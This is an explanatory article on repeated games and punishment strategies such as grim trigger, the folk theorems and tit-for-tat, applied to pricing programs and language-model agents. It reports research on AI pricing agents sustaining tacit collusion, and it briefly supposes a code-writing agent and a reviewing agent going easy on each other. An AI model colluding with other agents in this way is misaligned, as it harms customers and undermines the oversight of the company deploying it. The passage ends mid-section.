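# Punishment in repeated games and what it implies for interacting software agents

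## Repeated games and how they describe software agents

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can base its next choice on what the others did before. Economists use repeated games to model long-running relationships. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* that players can use what they know of the past to reward or punish one another, which allows outcomes that a single meeting would not.

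The players in the textbooks are firms, governments and people, but software now does some of the same work. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mention that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Whether the theory describes such programs is less obvious than it may look, because someone first has to decide which part of a program corresponds to each term in the theory.

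Suppose two online shops sell much the same product, and each uses a program to set its price. Every morning, each program reads the price the other shop posted the day before and then posts its own. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a human version, in which two merchants want to raise their prices together, but they would have to meet in secret to arrange it, and American law has banned such deals for well over a century. The two programs never meet and exchange only prices.

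### A game with two prices

Suppose each shop can post only a High or a Low price. The profits for one day are as follows, with the row seller's first and its rival's second.

| | Rival posts High | Rival posts Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller posts High** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **Seller posts Low** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

Customers are best off when both shops post Low.

Suppose the shops compete for only one day. If its rival posts High, a shop earns 15 by posting Low and 10 by posting High. If its rival posts Low, it earns 6 by posting Low and 2 by posting High. Low pays more in both cases, so it is a dominant action. Both shops therefore post Low and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both posted High, which makes this game a prisoner's dilemma.

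In a repeated game, a seller that undercuts its rival gains 5 today, but the rival can respond by posting Low from tomorrow on. The undercutter can then earn at most 6 a day instead of 10, so it loses at least 4 on every later day. Whether undercutting is worth it depends on how much the later days count and whether the rival would respond that way.

### The terms

The *stage game* is the single interaction that the players repeat, with its actions and payoffs. Here it is one day of pricing. A *history* is the list of everything the players have done so far. The two-price game has four possible histories after one day and sixteen after two.

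A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, writes it as a function from histories to actions. Course notes from MIT show that even in a game of two rounds, a strategy must specify five actions: one for the first round and one for each of the four ways that round could have gone. For ten rounds of the two-price game, a strategy must specify 349,525 actions.

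Most of those histories never happen, and two sellers that post High every day produce only one of them. Their strategies still specify a response to undercutting, and that unused response determines whether undercutting would have been profitable. Consider one seller with the rule "post High until someone posts Low, then post Low for ever", known as *grim trigger*, and another with the rule "post High whatever happens". Paired with a copy of itself, each posts High every day, so nobody could tell from the price record which pair produced it. An undercutter would end up worse off against grim trigger but would earn 15 a day indefinitely against the other seller.

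To compare whole streams of profit, game theorists use the *discounted payoff*. With u₀ for the first day's profit, u₁ for the second day's and so on, it is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The 1 − δ in front puts the result on the scale of a single day, so 10 every day comes out as 10. A seller that undercuts once and then faces Low for ever gets 15 on the first day and 6 on each later day, for a result of 15 − 9δ. Undercutting is therefore worse than the 10 it gives up when δ = 0.9, where the result is 6.9, but better when δ = 0.3, where it is 12.3.

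δ can be below 1 because players are impatient or because the game may end. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) describes the second case, in which δ can be the probability that there is a next round. When both reasons apply, δ is the product of the two factors. For example, a seller that values tomorrow's profit at 95 per cent of today's, and thinks its rival has a 90 per cent chance of still being in business tomorrow, has a δ of about 0.86.

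A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. This is a weak requirement in a repeated game because it applies only to the histories that the strategies actually produce. A Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on a threat that the player making it would never want to carry out. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* must meet the same requirement after every history, including those the strategies never produce. It does so if both sellers follow the strategy of posting Low every day, whatever has happened. The competitive outcome is therefore still an equilibrium when the game is repeated, but it is one among others, and the "folk theorems" establish how many others there are.

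A *deviation* is one player's departure from the behaviour that the others expect of it. *Punishment* is a change in another player's behaviour, after the deviation, that lowers the deviator's later payoff. A seller that posts Low every day, whatever its rival does, lowers the rival's payoff but does not punish it, because the seller's behaviour never changes. A change can be punishment whatever its motive. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested pricing and trading programs for punishment. They count a program that merely copies its rival's last price as enforcing high prices, provided that the copying makes price cuts unprofitable.

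The harshest punishment reduces a player's payoff to its *minmax value*, which *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) defines as the lowest payoff that the player's opponents "can hold him down to if he anticipates their actions". In the two-price game, a seller can earn at most 15 if its rival posts High and 6 if its rival posts Low, so its minmax value is 6, which is also what each seller earns under ordinary competition. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto point out that this coincidence is a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma. With more prices to choose from, a rival could price below the competitive level and reduce the seller's profit further, though it would usually hurt itself too.

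### What the terms stand for in a program

For a software agent, *payoff* can mean at least three things. If a programmer wrote the pricing rule by hand, the payoff is the owner's profit, which need not appear anywhere in the code. If the program was built by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward, the payoff is that reward. *Q-learning*, a classic reinforcement learning method, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error.

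In a *language-model agent*, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads the situation and chooses the actions. Ordinary software turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back to the model as text, and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). The agent's payoff is usually described in a sentence. Fish and colleagues built pricing agents this way and told them that their top priority was to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". They did not suggest that the agents should retaliate against low prices or avoid price wars.

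*History* is the information available to the program when it chooses. The Q-learning programs that Tran and Yu tested in their pricing game condition only on the previous round. In the two-price game, such a program would distinguish four situations and so have sixteen possible rules, leaving aside the first move and any randomness. These include grim trigger ("High if both posted High yesterday, otherwise Low") but not "Answer an undercut with ten days of Low, then forgive", because yesterday's prices are the same on the third day of the punishment as on the ninth.

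Language-model agents can draw on a longer history. Fish and colleagues gave each agent the last 100 rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software also gave it the notes it had written in the previous round, which can include information from more than 100 rounds back.

The *discount factor* is the hardest term to locate. Sometimes it is a number in the training code. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices and credited each price with the profit from that round plus the profits from later rounds, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round. In comparison runs they set the factor to 0, so later profits did not count and training gave the program no reason to avoid a price cut that its rival would punish. When they later calculated whether a deviation had been profitable, they mostly used 0.95, a value they chose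 for the analysis, not one used in training the program.

In other cases, no discount factor is specified. Fish and colleagues used only the phrase "in the long run" in their main prompts to tell agents how to weigh the future, although they also checked that their results survive an explicit instruction to discount it. For an agent that deals with strangers on a marketplace, the relevant quantity may be the chance of meeting the same counterpart again, which its owner may not know. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) offers a partial answer by studying strategies that remain in equilibrium across a range of discount factors, so that the conclusion does not depend on one value.

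### Where the fit is loose

An equilibrium describes players that would behave differently if it paid them to. A trained program may not be like that at all.

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to set prices against copies of itself. Its prices settled close to the competitive equilibrium, as the theory predicts for sellers that do not punish. Tran and Yu then multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which, like switching to a smaller currency unit, leaves every equilibrium unchanged in real terms. The competitive markup rose from 0.47 to 4.7, but the model kept adding the half unit it had learned to add to its cost. It had looked like a profit maximiser only because half a unit was close to the competitive markup at the scale it was trained on.

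Prompting has the same problem. Tran and Yu tested seven set-ups in which open models were given instructions but no training, and in six of them the models' real prices changed when the currency unit changed. These are not the strongest models available, and results vary. In a separate trading game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept its trading at about the competitive level in both a thin market and a deep one, as an equilibrium player would. It seems safest to check whether each program maximises its payoff, and to check again when its circumstances change.

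Copies raise a different difficulty, because the definition of Nash equilibrium considers a change in one player's strategy while the others stay fixed. Two shops that license the same model are still two players, since their profits are separate, but one policy sets both prices and any update to the model changes both shops' strategies at once. Suppose that two copies always chose the same price. The payoffs of 15 and 2 in the table would never occur, and because High would earn 10 and Low only 6, the policy would drift to High without any punishment. Real policies are partly random, so copies sometimes undercut each other, but they never do so systematically. Tran and Yu say this is why training against copies did not teach their pricing programs to respond to a rival's price.

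An agent's objective can also differ from its owner's. Developers train a commercial language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that people approve of; profit becomes a goal only when a user writes it into the prompt. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that gave GPT-4 the same goal. One added a reminder that pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and encouraged riskier experiments. Over 21 runs of 300 rounds with each prompt, the agents given that prompt typically set substantially lower prices, even though a game theorist would write down the same payoffs for both.

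One way round this is to treat the owner as the player and the program as the strategy the owner has picked. The payoff is then clearly the owner's profit, but the owner picks only once, or once a month, while players in the theory can reconsider after every round. If the program is the player, it does act in every round, but its aim may be unclear, or it may have none. Reid and colleagues caution that when they write of agents "competing" or "colluding" they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and are making no claim about intent. "Punishing" should be read in the same way.

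### Players and outsiders

Customers pay the prices in the two-price game, but the table does not include their losses. They are *outsiders*, meaning people who are affected by the players' choices but have no move of their own. When the sellers keep their prices at High without any agreement or message, at the customers' expense, the result is called *tacit collusion*.

The same numbers can describe two laboratories running programs that share a server. "High" becomes "send few requests" and "Low" becomes "send as many as possible". If both programs hold back, each gets 10 units of work done. If both flood the server, each gets 6. If only one floods, it gets 15 and the other gets 2. Flooding is dominant in a single round, the minmax value is 6, and the rule "hold back until someone floods, then flood" deters flooding at the same discount factors at which grim trigger deters undercutting.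 This time no outsider loses anything, and most people would be glad of the punishment.

The same mathematics describes both stories, because it includes only the players' payoffs. Wolitzky lists collusion among firms as an application alongside informal insurance, working relationships between firms and their suppliers, and the evolution of reciprocal altruism. In research on AI risk, too, agents can cause problems either by failing to sustain cooperation or by sustaining it too well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies its case studies under separate headings for miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and puts pricing algorithms at German petrol stations under collusion.

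The outsider can also be someone connected to the agents. A company might use one agent to write code and a second to review it. If each went easy on the other and expected the other to punish it for stopping, the company would be the outsider.

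## What the threat of punishment can sustain

Undercutting in the two-price game was unprofitable at δ = 0.9 and profitable at δ = 0.3, so the dividing line lies somewhere in between. Suppose both sellers follow grim trigger. A steady 10 a day is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, while undercutting today is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Staying at High is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56.

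A seller gains nothing by waiting to undercut, because it faces the same comparison on every later day. Once either seller has undercut, both post Low, and a seller that returned to High alone would earn 2 instead of 6. Grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least 5/9. Below that value, no threat can keep both prices at High every day, because grim trigger already holds an undercutter to its minmax value of 6 forever.

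The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* derives the general condition. Write v for what a player earns per round by cooperating, d for the most it can earn in one round by deviating, and p for what it earns per round afterwards. Grim trigger then deters deviation when

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − p).

A bigger temptation raises the threshold and a harsher punishment lowers it, though players may not be willing to carry out a harsh punishment.

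The formula also implies that collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose n identical sellers offer the same good and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, each earns M/n, where M is the monopoly profit. A seller that undercuts by a penny takes almost all of M for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with no profit. With v = M/n, d = M and p = 0, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99. The threshold rises because each extra seller reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit but not the profit from undercutting.

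Those thresholds are easier to meet than they look when prices change often, because δ measures discounting over a single round. A shop that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and changes its price daily has a δ of about 0.99986, which meets the threshold for roughly 7,000 sellers. So impatience is unlikely to be the obstacle for pricing software, provided the sellers expect to stay in the market and notice a price cut within a day.

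### The folk theorems

Patient sellers can sustain outcomes other than both posting High every day. Suppose both post High on six days out of ten, and on the other four seller A posts Low while seller B stays at High. A averages 12 and B averages 6.8. A is exploiting B, but B still earns more than the 6 it would get if it broke this pattern and A responded by posting Low for ever.

The folk theorems generalise this example. They are called that because game theorists knew the basic result long before anyone published it. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it on average. It is *individually rational* if every player gets more than its minmax value. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, set out the earlier versions, including those of Aumann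 and Shapley, Rubinstein, and Friedman (1971), before proving their own. All of these versions concern feasible payoffs in a game without a last round and assume that the players see everything the others have done.

| Version | Weight on the future | Payoffs covered | Equilibrium | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | δ close enough to 1 | Above minmax | Nash | Hold the deviator to its minmax value for ever |
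| Aumann and Shapley; Rubinstein | No discounting | Above minmax | Subgame-perfect | Hold the deviator down until it has lost its gain, then do the same to anyone who failed to punish |
| Friedman | δ close enough to 1 | Above a one-shot equilibrium | Subgame-perfect | Play the one-shot equilibrium for ever |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, two players | δ close enough to 1 | Above minmax | Subgame-perfect | Hold each other down for a fixed time, then return |
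| Fudenberg and Maskin, three or more players | δ close enough to 1 | Above minmax, if the dimension condition holds | Subgame-perfect | Hold the deviator down, then reward the punishers |

How close δ must be to 1 depends on the payoffs being sustained. Each set of payoffs has a threshold below 1, and the equilibrium exists at every δ above it. An outcome that leaves one player barely above its minmax value may need a δ extremely close to 1.

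The classical theorem holds because a deviation brings a limited gain once, while the punishment lasts forever, so a patient enough player loses by deviating. The theorem's weakness is that punishing may also hurt the punishers, who might prefer to stop. Aumann and Shapley, and Rubinstein, avoided this problem by assuming that players do not discount future payoffs. In their strategies, players punish a deviator only until it has lost what it gained. Any player that refuses to punish is punished next, as is any player that refuses to punish that one, and so on without end. Each punishment may have to last longer than the one it enforces, but without discounting, a long enough punishment can outweigh any gain.

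Discounting can break the chain of threats that keeps players willing to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin give a two-player game in which the punished player earns 0 per round while the punisher loses 2. The threat against a reluctant punisher must then be more severe than the original punishment, and the next threat more severe again. Making the punishment longer soon stops helping, because discounted rounds in the distant future add almost nothing to its severity.

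Friedman's theorem avoids the problem because its punishment, like that of grim trigger in the two-price game, is an equilibrium of the stage game, so no player gains by deviating from it alone. But the theorem covers only payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium. In the two-price game, this limit excludes no payoffs above the minmax value, because the minmax value and the competitive profit are both 6.

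The competitive profit and the minmax value differ if each shop can also post a third price, Dump. Suppose a shop that posts Dump always earns 0, while its rival earns 1 from High, 3 from Low and 0 from Dump. Low is still the dominant price and competition still yields 6 each, but the minmax value falls to 3. Friedman's theorem covers feasible profits above 6, and Fudenberg and Maskin's covers all feasible profits above 3. Their theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both shops post Low on three days out of four and Dump on the fourth. Each shop then averages 4.5, less than the 6 it would earn without punishment.

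Fudenberg and Maskin show that a single threat can make such outcomes subgame-perfect for two players. After any deviation, each player holds the other to its minmax value for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either player stops punishing early, the count starts again. A player that stops early can earn at most its minmax value in that round, and it delays the return to the original plan, where it earns more. The same threat therefore deters both the original deviation and stopping the punishment early, so no harsher punishment is needed.

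With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that keeps everyone's payoff low at once. The others must then punish only the deviator, which may lower their own payoffs, and receive a small bonus for it afterwards. This works only if the game allows a bonus for the punishers that the deviator does not share. The *dimension condition* guarantees that such a bonus is possible by requiring that the feasible payoffs of n players fill an n-dimensional region, so that each player's payoff can change separately from the others'.

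In one repeated game, three players each choose one of two options in every round. They each get 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options from each other, so the minmax value is 0. Even so, Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

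Suppose the players choose at random. At least two of them must give the same action a probability of at least 1/2, so the third can match them with a probability of at least 1/4. Let *a* be the lowest payoff that any equilibrium gives. A player that can get 1/4 now and at least *a* from then on will not accept less than (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*. So *a* must be at least that amount, which means *a* is at least 1/4. The players cannot make a deviator worse off than this without doing the same to themselves.

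### A known last day

All these results assume that no round is certain to be the last. Suppose the two shops know they will compete for exactly 365 days. On day 365 no later punishment is possible, so both post Low. Both can foresee this on day 364, so nothing they do that day affects day 365, and they post Low then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so Low every day is the only subgame-perfect outcome for any δ.

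Two shops can sustain High in a game they expect to last only a few days if the end is uncertain, but not under a year-long contract with a known end date. If δ is only the chance of another day and sellers do not otherwise discount, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) days on average, so the threshold of 5/9 corresponds to an expected 2.25 days.

The backward argument relies on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If it has several, the players can use a good one as a reward in the last round and a bad one as a punishment. *Repeated Games* works through a two-round case with two equilibria that give the first player 5 and 1. In round one, the players want an outcome that gives the first player 3, although that player could take 5 instead. If it accepts the 3, both play the better equilibrium in round two and it ends with 8. If it takes the 5, both play the worse one and it ends with 6. The second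 player earns 6 in round one from this arrangement, so it has no reason to object.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, extended this idea into a folk theorem for long games with a known end. The theorem requires the dimension condition and at least two different stage-game equilibrium payoffs for every player. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains that the proof has players threaten to spend a fixed number of final rounds in the deviator's worst equilibrium, which deters deviations shortly before the end. Earlier in the game, they can use the usual punishments of the infinite game. Since the final phase has a fixed length, it hardly affects the average payoff in a long enough game.

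Smith also found that the players do not all need two equilibrium payoffs at the start. In his three-player example, only player 3 has two, which are 2 and 3. The others can use the difference to make player 3 choose an action it dislikes for a while, and this changes player 2's incentives so that player 2 also has a second equilibrium payoff. Player 2's actions can then be controlled in the same way to give player 1 a second payoff. Without discounting, player 2 can receive more than one equilibrium payoff once the game has 5 rounds, and player 1 once it has 19. A player who cannot be given a second payoff through such steps gets its one-shot equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts. This applies to both sellers in the two-price game.

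Doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation even there. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that it follows a fixed rule whether or not it pays. To apply their method to the 365-day contract, without discounting, we can assume each seller believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will follow grim trigger to the end. With *k* days left, undercutting earns at most 15 + 6(*k* − 1). Following grim trigger earns 10*k* if the rival is of the fixed type, and at least 2 + 6(*k* − 1) if it is not. When those two amounts are weighted by 10 and 90 per cent, High is the better choice whenever at least 32 days remain, so the sellers can keep choosing it for the first 334 days. With a 1 per cent chance, the same calculation guarantees only the first 41 days.

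This assumption may be more natural for software than for people, since a shop often cannot see what rule its rival's program follows. But it does not make the outcome easier to predict. Fudenberg and Maskin show that different kinds of craziness, however improbable, can support all the outcomes of the infinite game.

An endless game does not guarantee cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna (1999), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets *x* while its victim gets −3. The discount factor δ starts close to 1 and declines towards 1/2, as it might in a relationship that is slowly winding down. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation requires δ to be at least (*x* − 2)/*x*. When *x* = 5, this threshold is 0.6, and δ eventually falls below it for good. Cooperation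 then unravels backwards from that point, even though there is no last round. When *x* = 4, the threshold is 0.5, which δ never reaches, and if the decline is slow enough, the players can sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs.

### The thermostat

In the Dump example, two shops punished each other into a worse result than competition. *Hell is game theory folk theorems* (2023), a dialogue by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes a much more extreme case in an imaginary simulation. One hundred prisoners each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100, and the temperature they all feel, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the dials. Each round lasts ten seconds, and each prisoner's payoff for the round is minus the temperature. The heat cannot kill them. Every dial is set to 99, although the prisoners would all be comfortable if they all chose 30.

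The prisoners follow a rule that begins by prescribing 99. If anyone sets a dial below the prescribed number, the rule prescribes 100 for the next round; otherwise it prescribes 99. A prisoner that turns its dial to 30 lowers the average by 0.69 degrees, to 98.31. In the next round everyone sets 100, which is 1 degree hotter than usual, so a prisoner whose δ is above 0.69 loses by turning its dial down. The outcome is also individually rational, though barely. If the other 99 prisoners set their dials to 100, the best that one prisoner can do is choose 30, which makes the temperature 99.3 degrees. Its minmax payoff is therefore −99.3, slightly worse than the −99 it gets when everyone follows the rule.

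Many readers objected in the comments that no sensible prisoner would punish someone for making the room cooler. One reply was that refusing to punish is itself a deviation, which the others also punish. A prisoner that chooses 30 during a punishment round lowers the temperature from 100 degrees to 99.3, but it prolongs the punishment by a round and so suffers 100 instead of 99 next time. It gains 0.7 degrees and then loses 1. If δ is at least 0.7, nobody gains by departing from the rule after any history, and the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

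The prisoners all have the same payoff, so the dimension condition fails, as it did in the three-player matching game, where the shared payoff could not fall below 1/4. Benoît and Krishna, following work by Wen, explain that the lower limit for players with equivalent payoffs is the payoff the best-placed player can secure for itself, which may be well above the ordinary minmax value. This limit does not protect the prisoners, because when all the dials are at 100, each of them can secure only −99.3.

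Commenters on jessicata's post also discussed whether such an outcome would last. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by acting alone, but two prisoners who turned their dials to 30 together would bring the temperature down to 98.6 even if the other 98 punished them for ever. One commenter suggested a stricter concept, *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which no group can gain by acting together either. A follow-up post, *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, also argues that the 99-degree version is not robust. The remedy, as its title suggests, is a milder temperature. If *k* prisoners rebel, they can bring the temperature down to 100 − 0.7*k*, so two are enough to improve on 99 degrees, while improving on 65 would take 51.

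Another commenter noticed that a prisoner who always set 99 and never joined in a punishment would do just as well as the rest, as long as nobody deviated. So in equilibrium the prisoners have no positive reason to stay ready to punish. Others said that players whose interests coincide so completely would surely cooperate, or asked how anyone could have ended up at 99. These seem like good reasons not to expect the thermostat outcome in practice, but they don't count against the theorem, which concerns what happens once everyone expects the rule to hold.

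### Possible outcomes and likely ones

The proofs all assume that each player already expects the others to follow a particular plan, including their responses to deviations that have never occurred. They then show that no player would want to depart from the plan. They do not explain how the players came to share those expectations, or how a program that learns by trial and error would arrive at such a plan.

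The theorems also allow too many outcomes to be useful as forecasts. One commenter on the thermostat post observed that there are equilibria at every temperature from 30 to 99.3, so we learn very little about how hot the prisoners are from knowing that they are in equilibrium. Similarly, in the two-price game, if two pricing programs are patient and can see each other's prices, the possible results include 10 each, 12 for one and 6.8 for the other, and ordinary competition at 6 each.

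## Threats that an agent would carry out

Suppose each shop can post Dump, as in the earlier example, and follows the rule "post High until someone undercuts, then post Dump for ever". An undercutter would earn 15 on the first day and at most 3 on every later day, so undercutting does not pay when δ is at least 5/12. The rule is a Nash equilibrium above that threshold, which is lower than grim trigger's 5/9. But a shop that has just been undercut would do better to abandon its threat, because it would earn 0 a day for ever by following the rule and at least 3 a day by posting Low. A rival that understands this has no reason to fear the threat.

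A threat is *credible* if the player that made it would want to carry it out when the time came. Every threat in a subgame-perfect equilibrium is credible. Checking directly whether an equilibrium is subgame-perfect seems impossible, because there are infinitely many histories and a player has infinitely many alternative strategies after each one.

### Checking one departure at a time

The *one-shot deviation principle* makes it much easier to check whether strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They do exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by changing its action in one round and then returning to its strategy, so there is no need to check longer or more complicated deviations.

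Dall'Ara sketches, in a handout on repeated games, the proof that a player who can gain by departing from its strategy can also gain by departing in just one round. Suppose a player could gain from a plan that departs from its strategy in many rounds, perhaps infinitely many. Because of discounting, rounds in the distant future add almost nothing to its payoff, so it would still gain if it returned to its strategy for good after some late enough round. That leaves a finite number of departures. If the last one raises the player's payoff from that point on, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If it does not, the player can drop it without losing anything and check the one before. Repeating this step eventually finds a profitable one-shot deviation.

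### Tit-for-tat

*Tit-for-tat* posts High on the first day and then copies whatever the rival posted the day before. A program that matches its competitor's last price is playing this strategy, which became famous for its success in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Tit-for-tat depends only on yesterday's prices, so there are four cases to check. In each, the rival follows tit-for-tat, and the seller either does the same or departs from it for one day.

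| Yesterday (seller, rival) | Tit-for-tat posts | Seller's profits if it follows | Seller's profits if it departs once | Following is best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | High | 10, 10, 10, … | 15, 2, 15, 2, … | δ ≥ 5/8 |
| High, Low | Low | 15, 2, 15, 2, … | 10, 10, 10, … | δ ≤ 5/8 |
| Low, High | High | 2, 15, 2, 15, … | 6, 6, 6, … | δ ≥ 4/9 |
| Low, Low | Low | 6, 6, 6, … | 2, 15, 2, 15, … | δ ≤ 4/9 |

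If a seller undercuts once and then returns to tit-for-tat, it copies its rival's High while the rival copies its Low, and the two keep swapping prices forever. The undercutter's discounted average daily profit is (15 + 2δ)/(1 + δ), which is no more than 10 when δ is at least 5/8.

A seller whose rival undercut it yesterday chooses between the same two streams of profit. If it retaliates, it earns 15 today and its profits alternate from then on. If it overlooks the undercut and posts High, both shops return to High and it earns 10 a day. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only when δ is at most 5/8. A seller patient enough to resist undercutting would rather not punish it, except at exactly 5/8, where it is indifferent.

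Even δ = 5/8 fails after both shops have posted Low. Tit-for-tat would keep them there at 6 a day, but a shop that posted High for one day would start an alternation worth 7 a day to it. It would stay at Low only if δ were at most 4/9. No δ meets all the conditions, so tit-for-tat is never subgame-perfect in the two-price game.

Tit-for-tat can be subgame-perfect with other payoffs, but only at a single value of δ. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derived the exact conditions in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*. If the victim of an undercut earned 1 instead of 2, all four thresholds in the table would become 5/9, and tit-for-tat would be subgame-perfect only at δ = 5/9. Kalai and colleagues call such an equilibrium "accidental". At that value, every sequence of prices is an equally good reply to tit-for-tat, so a seller has no positive reason to follow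 it.

They also proved that the problem affects every strategy that reacts only to the rival's actions. Suppose seller B uses such a strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. B's plan is then the same after any two histories that differ only in B's own actions. Seller A is playing a best response to that plan, so it must earn the same after both histories. If this is true over a range of A's discount factors, A's profits must match day by day. Each of the four outcomes gives A a different profit, so the prices must match day by day as well. B's past choices therefore have no effect on what happens later, and B has no reason to post anything but Low. Constant Low is the only equilibrium of this kind that survives small changes in δ.

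Tit-for-tat can still deter undercutting. If a program is certain to copy a seller's last price, the seller loses by undercutting whenever δ is above 5/8. A program hard-coded to copy needs no incentive to do so. But a player that reconsiders after every round needs a strategy that takes its own past conduct into account, so that it can tell an unprovoked undercut from a response to its own.

### One punishment for each player

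Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that punishments need not depend on the size of the deviation, its date or anything that came before. In his *simple strategy profiles*, *n* players need only *n* + 1 paths, where a path lists what everyone does in each round from then on. One is the path the players intend to follow. Each of the others is the punishment for one player, whatever that player did wrong.

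In a simple strategy profile, play starts on the intended path. If one player departs from the path in progress, everyone switches to the beginning of that player's punishment. The same rule applies during punishments, so a player that resists its own punishment restarts it, and a player that fails to help punish someone else is punished instead. If several players deviate at once, the path continues as if nothing had happened. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) calls a simple strategy profile a *simple penal code* when it is subgame-perfect, and proposes a training method that penalises such arrangements.

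By the one-shot deviation principle, testing a simple strategy profile comes down to one inequality, which Sivachandran and Paleja call the *sustainability condition*. For each player, in each round of each path, it requires

G ≤ δ(V − P).

G is the most the player could gain in that round by departing from the path. V is the total discounted value of staying on the path from the next round on, and P is the value of the player's punishment from its beginning. The left side is the player's immediate gain from departing, and the right side is the resulting loss from the next round on.

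Simple profiles suffice because whatever follows a deviation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium must itself be an equilibrium, so it cannot leave the deviator worse off than that player's worst equilibrium. Abreu proved that, with discounting, each player has a worst equilibrium. Replacing every threat against a player with that equilibrium never weakens deterrence. A simple subgame-perfect equilibrium can therefore sustain any path that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can. Players don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime", as Abreu puts it, because a punishment harsh enough to deter the most tempting deviation also deters trivial ones, and it doesn't lower anyone's payoff as long as nobody deviates.

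### Pricing below cost

If the shops can price below cost, a punishment much shorter than grim trigger's can be more effective. In this version of the game, Dump is replaced with an even lower price, Slash, at which a shop loses money on every sale.

| | Rival posts High | Rival posts Low | Rival posts Slash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller posts High** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 | 0, −6 |
| **Seller posts Low** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 | 1, −5 |
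| **Seller posts Slash** | −6, 0 | −5, 1 | −4, −4 |

Low is still the dominant price in a single round. If the rival posts Slash, a seller can earn at most 1, by posting Low, so the minmax value falls from 6 to 1.

Both shops now adopt the following plan. They post High. If either deviates, both post Slash the next day and return to High the day after. If either does not post Slash when the plan calls for it, both post Slash again the next day. Economists call this pattern *stick and carrot*, because the return to High rewards the shops for accepting the loss.

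A shop that undercuts High earns 15 instead of 10 today, a gain of 5. Tomorrow it earns −4 instead of 10, a loss of 14. It prefers to stay at High when 5 ≤ 14δ, or when δ is at least 5/14 (about 0.36).

The threat also has to be credible. On a day when both shops should post Slash, one could post Low instead and earn 1 rather than −4, again a gain of 5. It would then have to post Slash the next day instead of returning to High, which again costs it 14. So the same condition, δ ≥ 5/14, makes both shops willing to take the loss, including the one that did nothing wrong.

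At δ = 5/14 both constraints bind: a shop is indifferent about undercutting High and indifferent about avoiding the punishment. The punishment, measured from its first day, is then worth

(9/14)(−4) + (5/14)(10) = 1.

This is the minmax value, so no punishment can be harsher. If δ is below 5/14, no threat can keep both shops at High every day. If δ is only the chance of another day, the game has to last about 1.6 days on average for the threat to work, compared with 2.25 for grim trigger.

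Real markets may not offer a price with such convenient payoffs. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) discusses Abreu's work on oligopolies, which are markets with a few large firms. He found that the best symmetric punishments there have this stick-and-carrot form. If the firms are patient enough, these punishments hold every firm to its minmax value. Otherwise, a punishment that treats the deviator differently from the other firms can be harsher than any symmetric one, but Abreu found its structure too complicated to describe as fully.

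### When both would rather forgive

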